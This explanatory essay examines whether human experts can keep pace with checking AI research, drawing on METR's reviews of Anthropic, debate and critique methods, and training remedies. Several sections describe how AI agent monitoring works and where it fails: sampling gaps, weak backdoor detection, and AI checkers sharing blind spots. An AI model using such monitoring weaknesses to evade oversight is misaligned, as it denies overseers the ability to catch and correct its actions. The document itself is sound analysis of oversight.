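For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR interviewed researchers and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding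 Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

AI mostly speeds up research by helping people. According to the website Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

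### What people at Anthropic still check

People still choose the problems and decide which results to believe. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude that could see how the session ended. But at 127 other moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

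People give much less attention to what AI agents do from day to day. In August the agents made over a billion decisions, and software blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. It sends the 50 or so that it ranks as most urgent to a person.

Reading 50 transcripts at half an hour each takes 25 hours. Reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours a week, or 1,250 people working full time, so the company has to rank transcripts to choose which ones people read. As in legal document review, people can test the ranking by reading a sample of the transcripts it leaves out. But if they read 50 of these and find nothing wrong, as many as 6% of the other omitted transcripts could still contain a problem. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000, which would take 38 people working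 full time. The number of capable reviewers therefore limits how much the company can know about its own agents.

An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. A test on past claude.ai incidents found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Even so, human review has become a bottleneck because engineers now submit much more code.

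Anthropic's staff have traditionally started with tasks that someone else specified, such as fixing an export button. With experience they take on broader problems, such as finding out why a network is slow, and the most senior people decide what a team should build. Claude now does much of the early work in this expert pipeline. Employees also used to ask one another for small favours, which one employee says created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster, but newcomers could lose some of the contact through which tacit knowledge spreads.

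### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The argument is based on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment.

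Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

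A conclusion that depends on models' limited ability becomes less reliable as models improve. The reviewers also worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but not whether the models behaved as described. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

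An earlier review shows two kinds of error that outsiders can find. Anthropic's February report used a staff survey as evidence that AI could not yet automate research, and METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". A careful reader with no research experience could have caught this. METR's other objections took experience: the sample was small, the framing was poor, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence.

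In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version of the risk report, released in August, had said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

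Readers cannot repeat most of this checking because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for assessing the speed-up. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Publishing the evidence would not have resolved every question, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of it.

By the test for nominal sign-off, METR has the skill to check Anthropic's claims but less of the time, information and authority to do so. The assessment of the speed-up took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that since October six METR staff have had almost the same access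 as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. This gives them more time and information but no power to stop a project.

METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people who know enough to check a developer's research have often studied or worked with its researchers. Training more experts would make it easier to find independent ones.

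### Three responses to slow human checking

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 20 of them for checking, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 28 hours, 71% of which is checking. Even if everything else took no time, the project could be only five times faster.

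One response is AI-based oversight, in which AI systems check other AI systems' work or help people judge it. In its 2023 announcement *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI proposed to "leverage AI systems to assist evaluation of other AI systems". Anthropic describes a future in which people and AI together "build the systems needed to verify" AI's work. If this succeeds, people could judge work they could not do or check alone.

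Another response is to automate work no faster than people can check it. Catalini and colleagues call for "scaling our bandwidth for verification alongside our capacity for execution". In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and falls much less. More and more work therefore falls into the "Runaway Risk Zone", where it is cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up.

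The remaining response is to rely on human checking only until AI can take over much of the work. In 2023, OpenAI announced the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would do much of the work of making stronger systems safe. People would have to establish that this first AI researcher was trustworthy, but would not have to check every later result. Anthropic considers it possible that future models will be "sufficiently aligned" to find solutions that people have not, but also that small faults will compound from one model to the next until people lose control.

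A developer can hold both positions. Anthropic uses Claude to review code, wants the option to slow down, and is giving Claude more research to lead. The disagreement is mostly about how long people must be able to check AI's work, and what developers should do if people can't.

### Critique, debate and training on weaker supervision

In the simplest kind of AI assistance, critique, a model points out a possible fault and a person decides whether it is real. This helps because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. A junior lawyer might never notice that a definition on page 3 undermines a clause on page 40, but could understand the problem once a model pointed it out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People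 working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent faults than the critic did alone.

A critique can also mislead a person who cannot tell a real fault from one that only sounds plausible. Debate adds an opponent, so that two models defend different answers and try to expose each other's mistakes while a person or a weaker model judges. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

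Khan and colleagues tested whether debate between AI models helps judges reach correct answers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Human judges got 88% right with debate, compared with 60% without help. However, these judges had the skill to understand the story and lacked only access to it. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which used weaker models as judges, debate helped when the judge lacked the text, but results on other tasks were mixed.

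Debate may also work less well as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play games in which one oversees the other. They measured the gap on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage normally means winning about ten games in eleven. They estimated that, with a 400-point gap, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debates but only 10.0% of the time when the overseer had to find a backdoor in code.

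A different method changes how a model learns. Developers train a strong model on the imperfect answers of a weaker supervisor and hope that it picks up what the supervisor meant, not the supervisor's mistakes. They measure success as the share of a gap that the strong model closes:

gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct answers, a result of 70% recovers half the gap.

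In April 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to a team of Claude agents. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. In the example above, recovering 23% of the gap would give 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%. The agents designed every experiment themselves, so the result is also evidence that AI can do safety research.

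The comparison was uneven because two people working 40 hours each would have had only a tenth of the agents' time. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. More importantly, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. They could score the results because they already had the correct answers, but developers need these methods most for questions whose answers nobody knows.

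People assisted by AI sometimes do better than either would alone. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave non-experts an unreliable chatbot to help with difficult exam questions. The non-experts outperformed both the chatbot and their own unaided efforts. However, Gan and Gan observe that such experiments take the person's ability as given. The experiments do not show how well the same people would judge the chatbot after using it for five years.

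### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

The main objection to AI-based oversight, raised by Catalini and colleagues, is that the AI checking a piece of work may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote it. Suppose a hypothetical piece of software has 1,000 errors and two AI reviewers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, only 10 errors get past both. But if 50 of the 1,000 are errors that every copy of the model misses, about 53 get past both, even though each reviewer still misses 10% overall. Adding eight more copies would still leave those 50.

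A person who misses 30% of errors is a much worse reviewer than either copy. But if the person's misses are unrelated to the model's, having them check after the two copies would reduce the 53 remaining errors to about 16. The value of human checkers therefore depends on both how many errors they miss and whether they miss the same ones as the AI.

There is some direct evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for having another company's model do the checking. But answering test questions is a different task from looking for faults in someone else's work, so the overlap could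 be smaller in practice.

Supporters of AI-based oversight can also reply that developers can train or instruct a checker to look for flaws in the work, which is the purpose of both critique and debate. The reviewers in the Bun rewrite had such instructions and found many bugs but missed 19. Proof checkers are a stronger remedy where they apply, because they do not share a language model's blind spots.

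People share blind spots too, especially if they had the same training. Anthropic's engineers missed the bugs behind its past incidents, and Claude would have caught about a third of them. This is good evidence that people and AI miss different things. It is weaker evidence that Claude can find its own mistakes, because engineers had written that code. Now that Claude writes most of the code, Anthropic could repeat the analysis on recent incidents.

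### Why the number of human checkers divides the positions

Suppose the amount of AI research that needs an expert's judgment doubles every year, while the number of experts grows by 10%. After three years there is eight times as much work and 1.33 times as many experts, so each has six times as much to check. If the number of experts instead falls by 10% a year, each has 11 times as much.

AI assistance could close the gap only if it made each expert 6 or 11 times as fast without making them miss more errors. If developers automated only as much research as people can check, research could grow by 10% a year with a growing workforce but would have to shrink with a declining one. With fewer experts, developers would give up more research by slowing down, so they would be less likely to do it. The shortage also makes handing the work over to AI researchers more tempting and more dangerous,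 because fewer people could tell whether those AIs were trustworthy.

All three approaches need some human experts. Researchers can find out whether debate works only by comparing the judges' decisions with answers they trust, and someone has to decide whether the first automated researcher is safe to rely on. Slower automation needs the most experts, and for the longest time. A pause would do little for human checking unless people used the time to train as experts.

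The dispute over pace is partly about whether one company should slow down alone. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down together. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin replied with a list of company actions that seemed to conflict with this, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and Claude's lead in 26% of that research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call. He defended a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises standards for the whole industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

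Anthropic expects it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that pausing alone would mainly change which company was ahead. This argument is reasonable if its competitors are less careful. But while each company waits for the others, competition determines how fast they automate research, whether or not people can check the work.

### Evidence that would change people's minds

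Researchers could settle parts of this disagreement with experiments.

| Question | How to test it | What the answer would support |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI writers and checkers miss the same errors? | Plant errors in AI research and compare what models and people miss | If they do, slower automation and more independent human experts; if not, more AI checking |
| Can novices with AI help match unaided experts? | Give both groups the same work, including errors that the AI misses | If they can, fewer experts and shorter training; if not, protecting the expert pipeline |
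| Can people learn fast enough? | Measure time to competence and compare it with the growth in what AI can do | If they can, pacing automation to human checking; if not, AI assistance or a longer slowdown |
| Do AI researchers stay reliable when nobody can score their work? | Hide the correct answers from both the AI and its reviewers, then compare afterwards | If they do, handing over more research; if not, keeping people in charge of it |

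A test that compares novices with experts needs to include errors that the AI misses, because those errors show whether the novice contributes anything. If the test contains only errors that the AI can find, a novice who repeats the AI's findings will look like an expert.

AI is currently improving faster than people can be trained to check its work. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. Both figures are for tasks that the models complete successfully half the time. If the trend continued for two years, the 12 hours would grow to 768, or about 19 weeks of full-time work. Someone who started a two-year course in early 2026 to learn to check AI research that would take a person a day and a half would finish it facing projects that would take a person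 more than four months.

The trend may not last, and checking a four-month project may take less than four months. But a longer project usually involves more decisions, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Training programmes for people who review AI work would therefore do better to teach them how to choose which steps to examine than to prepare them to check the tasks models can do today.

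## What the cases share, where they differ and which remedies fit

The nine cases differ most in how soon anyone would notice a shortage of checkers and in what else could catch the errors. The table's entries on visibility, other checks and rebuilding are judgments based on the evidence in each case, not measurements.

| Case | Who controls the intake | Time to competence | When a shortage shows | Another check | Rebuilding lost skill |
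|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear work and COBOL | Governments and companies, through the work they order | Up to 10 years for a weapons designer | When work restarts or the rules suddenly change | Tests of materials; running old and new programs side by side | Slow and expensive |
| Radiology | Hospital training programmes | At least 5 years after medical school | Early, as open posts and slow results | Later tests, for some diagnoses | At least 5 years |
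| Colonoscopy | Hospitals | About 300 examinations for finding growths | Only if someone measures unaided detection | Laboratories check the growths doctors find, not those they miss | Possibly quick |
| Software | Employers | No agreed standard | Late, when something unusual breaks | Tests, compilers and some proofs | Hard for old systems |
| Law | Law schools and firms | Several years after law school | Soon for invented cases; late or never for weak advice | Citation searches; opposing lawyers in court | Years of practice |
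| Mathematics and science | Universities and funders | About 10 years for an experienced referee | About 10 years after admissions fall | Proof checkers; experiments | About 10 years |
| Grading AI | Platforms, which hire people others have trained | 14 years' experience on average for one major test | When an audit finds wrong answers | Second experts | Depends on the profession |
| Oversight under the EU AI Act | Organisations that use AI | Depends on the job | Possibly never without unaided tests | Later outcomes, for some uses | Depends on the job |
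| AI developers' research | The developers | Unknown, as the work keeps changing | Unknown | AI reviewers; experiments with known answers | Unknown |

People notice a shortage of experts early where work has to wait for a qualified person. American hospitals need a physician's final reading before Medicare will pay for a scan, so a lack of radiologists leads to unfilled jobs and slow results. A shortage is easier to miss where work can go ahead without a proper check. A software company can merge unreviewed code, and a bank's AI system will score loan applicants even if its overseer couldn't spot a mistake. The professions that report the worst shortages may therefore be the ones that still check their work.

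Long training matters less where people have another way to find errors. Mathematicians take as long to train as almost anyone in the table, but Lean can check a very long proof once someone has read the statement. Private legal advice has no such check. Each firm decides alone how many juniors to train, a reliable reviewer needs years of practice, and a client may not discover a missing clause until it causes a loss. The argument for a coming shortage fits this work best, although law firms still hire many graduates.

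Several cases count against the worry that too few experts will be able to check AI work. Hospitals trained more radiologists after Hinton advised them to stop. The NNSA could still tell that its new Fogbank was faulty, and it produced the first refurbished warhead about 18 months later. Experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after using AI, and one engineer directed the rewrite of half a million lines of code with few known faults. Expertise has plainly run short in nuclear work, COBOL, radiology and the running of large conferences, but AI taking over junior work caused none of these shortages.

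### Four failures that look alike

Reviewers can miss errors for several reasons, though people often blame a lack of expertise. An organisation may have too few people who can do the checking, or its reviewers' skills may have faded. Skilled reviewers may lack time or authority, or the work may be beyond anyone's ability to judge.

Radiology has too few people, especially in subspecialties such as children's imaging. Machine-learning conferences have too few area chairs, and France had too few people with recent experience of building reactors. Cases where novices never learned to check work are also shortages, even if the novices have the right job title and are included in the headcount.

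The Polish endoscopists are the best-known example of skill that may have faded, though their workload changed at the same time. Gan and Gan distinguish faded skill from two other problems. A reviewer may defer to the tool despite being able to do the work alone, or may not have followed the situation closely enough to take over. Practising technique would not stop a reviewer from deferring, nor would it let a pilot know what the aircraft had been doing for the past ten minutes.

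The most common failure in these cases is that reviewers lacked time or authority. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a denial. Reviewers at Livermore wanted more tests of a bomb before production but could not insist on them. The monitors at Vogtle predicted the delays almost exactly, but the managers kept to their schedule. Hiring more reviewers can give each one more time, but only if the employer doesn't use them to approve more work at the same speed.

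None of the cases clearly shows work beyond any human's ability to judge. Nobody could read all 43.1 million lines of Axiom's proof, but a proof checker can check them, and people can read the statement they prove. Fogbank comes closer, because its original makers did not know that the impurity mattered. Catalini and colleagues predict from a model that AI agents will do more and more long projects that people cannot feasibly verify. AI research is probably where people would first find out whether that prediction is right.

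A test with planted errors can help tell these failures apart. Suppose a hospital's reviewers miss 60% of the errors under normal working conditions. If they find most of the errors when given an hour per case, they need more time. If they still miss them with the extra time but scored much better three years ago, their skill has probably faded. If two specialists find nearly all of the errors and the other reviewers never could, the hospital has too few specialists. If the country's best specialists also fail with unlimited time, training more people like them will not help. A test cannot show whether the hospital would act on a reviewer's objection, so someone also has to check what happened after past objections.

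Hiring more juniors directly addresses only a shortage of people, and only once the juniors have become competent. It can also reduce the practice each junior gets. If AI leaves 6,000 scans a year for trainees to read unaided, increasing the number of trainees from 20 to 40 cuts each one's share from 300 scans to 150.

### What each remedy costs and leaves unsolved

| Remedy | Who pays | How long it takes | What it cannot fix |
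|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators | Training programmes or employers | Often weeks for one procedure; unknown for broad judgment | Errors that nobody thought to simulate |
| Practice cases that AI selects or writes | Training programmes | Months to build a library, then years of practice | Errors that the AI and its teachers don't recognise |
| Work reserved for unaided practice | Employers, through slower output | Soon for existing experts; years for novices | Too few trainees; rare cases |
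| Publicly funded training places | Taxpayers | The full time to competence | Faded skill; too few cases to learn from |
| Training levy | All employers that owe it | Time to set up, then the time to competence | Training that teaches little |

### Evidence on simulators

The strongest evidence that designed practice can replace ordinary work comes from medicine. *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) combined 14 studies with a total of 633 learners. Deliberate practice means repeating a well-defined task at a suitable level of difficulty, with measurement and feedback. Learners often move on only after reaching a set standard. In one study, trainees practised stitching on a video trainer until they had reached the required level 12 times.

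All 14 studies favoured simulation. The reported combined effect was a correlation of 0.71 between type of training and later skill. With two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a gap of about two standard deviations, so the average learner trained on a simulator would outscore about 98% of learners in the other group.

That is a very large effect for a teaching method, and the comparisons may explain part of it. Four of the studies, with 202 of the learners, only compared scores before and after simulator training, so they show that people learned something but not whether they learned more than they would have on a ward. *Comment on “Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance”* (Walsh, 2014) raised another problem, with a later trial in spinal anaesthesia. One group received simulation on top of the normal curriculum while the other received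 only the curriculum, so the first group may have done better simply because it had more teaching.

Most of the studies that McGaghie and colleagues combined concern procedures, such as inserting a catheter. Two, with 206 learners, taught people to recognise heart sounds, which is closer to checking. But the researchers say that their analysis does not cover medical decision-making or judgment under pressure, and that nobody knew whether deliberate practice suits these skills.

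Later reviews partly fill these gaps. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* (Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simulation can replace teaching on patients. In 21 studies that compared the two, nursing students who used simulation scored 0.96 standard deviations higher, which would put the average one ahead of about 83% of those taught on patients. Small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing, so the true effect is probably smaller. The reviewers conclude only that simulation may be as good as patient-based teaching.

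There is also some evidence on judgment. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which virtual patients taught clinical reasoning better when sessions lasted more than 30 minutes, included several versions of a case and gave immediate feedback. Studies have not consistently found that virtual reality improves critical thinking.

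How long the benefit lasts is less certain. Xu and colleagues found little consistent evidence beyond five months. They also cite a 2025 review of resuscitation training, in which skills lasted up to 12 months when training included feedback from devices, video or simulation, but declined after six months with traditional teaching. A profession that replaces daily work with simulators would therefore have to keep funding refresher training.

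Better test scores may not mean better work. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education*, a review of 30 randomised trials, found that simulation training improved surgical skill by 0.82 standard deviations, but only three of the trials reported results for patients. None of the 24 publications in *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair* showed that the skill carried over to real operations. The obstetric review lists expensive equipment, a lack of protected time and too few teachers with the right expertise as the main obstacles. Simulators therefore need some of the same scarce experts, though one expert may be able to write a case that hundreds of people practise on.

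These results make it plausible that, for specific procedures, an hour of simulation teaches more than an hour of ordinary work, a possibility that Catalini and colleagues' equation rules out. The studies don't measure the ratio between the two, because they compare whole courses and the groups often spent different amounts of time learning. For contracts or scientific papers, the ratio could be much lower.

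### Finding the cases a trainee has missed

Ordinary work gives trainees uneven practice. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026) quotes an estimate that 29 of the 30 cases a resident sees in a day may be routine. The article describes a study led by NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, in which AI tracked the conditions residents had seen. The AI identified gaps and suggested the kinds of case they needed with more than 90% accuracy. Residents then received extra teaching cases and kept all their real ones.

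McKee (2024), in *Using AI to Increase Residents’ Exposure to Important Pathologies*, describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the project. Specialists in bone and muscle imaging listed 140 important conditions and ranked them by priority for each year of training. Three radiologists assembled 2,885 teaching cases. A version of GPT-4 identified which conditions each resident had already seen, and an algorithm chose three more cases a day to fill the gaps, or about 60 over a four-week rotation with 20 working days.

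The team compared these residents with 56 earlier or separate rotations that had no extra cases. The number of different important conditions residents saw rose by 114% in the first year of radiology training, 65% in the second and 113% in the third. But a system that picks conditions a resident hasn't seen will almost inevitably raise this number. Someone who has studied one example of a rare fracture may still miss the next one, so the results show that residents saw a wider range of conditions, but not that they became better at diagnosis. To measure skill, the hospital could take residents who had the extra cases and residents who didn't, and test both groups on new scans with the AI switched off.

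AI can also help write teaching material. *MedTutor* (Jang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up information and builds lessons around case reports to teach medical residents. Such tools could make practice easier to provide in fields that have few teaching libraries. But if the same model writes the practice cases and later does the work, trainees may never practise on the errors that the model cannot recognise. Teachers could reduce this risk by including real mistakes discovered through later tests or court rulings.

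Using AI during practice is different from using it to choose practice cases. In *Learning from the machine*, eight radiology residents interpreted 500 chest X-rays. After the first 150, one group used detection software as a second reader for the next 200, while the other group worked without it. The researchers concluded that the software was not an effective learning tool. A study of eight people could easily have missed a modest benefit, but this one gives training programmes little reason to accept AI-assisted reading as a substitute for unaided practice.

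### Reserving work for people

An employer can set aside some real work for practice without AI. Wu, for example, recommends that trainees interpret an image before they see the AI's answer. Unlike a simulator, real work brings new and awkward cases that nobody designed.

The cost is ongoing, and employers who bear little of the harm from errors have less reason to pay it. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the intermediate checker catches 50% of errors when the checker first fails, but only 23% if it bears 30% of the harm. Insurers and other organisations whose mistakes mainly harm others would therefore probably reserve enough work for people only if they faced a legal requirement or greater liability. Gan and Gan would base the amount on the share of errors people must be able to catch, not on a fixed number of hours.

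Reserving work for humans keeps existing experts in practice, and does so sooner than any programme can train new ones. But it does not create junior posts by itself, and an employer could meet a practice requirement by giving all the reserved cases to seniors. A rule meant to protect the supply of future experts would have to set aside some of those cases for trainees and require funding for a senior to discuss the trainees' mistakes with them.

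### Who should pay for new trainees

Public funding lets a government keep training people while employers are cutting back. It suits medicine and doctoral research, where programmes already admit people to a set number of places. Supporting 1,000 new doctoral students a year on stipends of $40,000 would cost $200 million a year once five cohorts were enrolled, not counting tuition, laboratories or supervision. The government would have to start before the shortage appeared and accept that some students might qualify when there was a surplus of experts.

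Adding training places enlarges a workforce slowly, as in radiology, and trainees learn little if AI handles all the cases suitable for practice. A funder could therefore require programmes to show that trainees get enough practice without AI, and to publish the trainees' results on tests with planted errors.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the means of verification as public goods, widen access to simulated practice, and make companies liable for the harm that unverified AI systems cause. They use a model to explain why private companies might underinvest in checking, but they don't show which of these policies would be worth the money.

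A training levy addresses Becker's problem, in which one firm pays for training and another hires the graduate. Suppose two law firms each owe a levy of $1 million a year, and only the first trains associates, 20 of them. If the fund pays the first firm $100,000 per trainee, that firm gets $2 million back, half of it from the firm that may later hire its associates away.

Since 2017, England's apprenticeship levy has required employers to pay 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million. They can use the money to train and assess apprentices, but not to pay their wages. Apprenticeship starts fell by about a quarter in the first full year, although the government changed other rules at the same time. A law firm's main training costs are the associate's salary and the partner's time, so a similar levy would leave much of the gap that AI opens unfilled.

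A fund that pays for each trainee also gives firms a reason to relabel training they already provide. It could withhold part of the money until trainees pass an independent, unaided test. This would be easier in law, where professional bodies already examine entrants, than in software, where there is no agreed standard for what a competent reviewer must be able to do.

None of these remedies gives reviewers more authority. Employers can do that quickly by limiting each reviewer's caseload and letting reviewers stop a decision until someone answers their objection. Where no person can judge the work, Gan and Gan's alternatives to a human reserve are more useful: finding another reliable check, delaying the decision or suspending the service.
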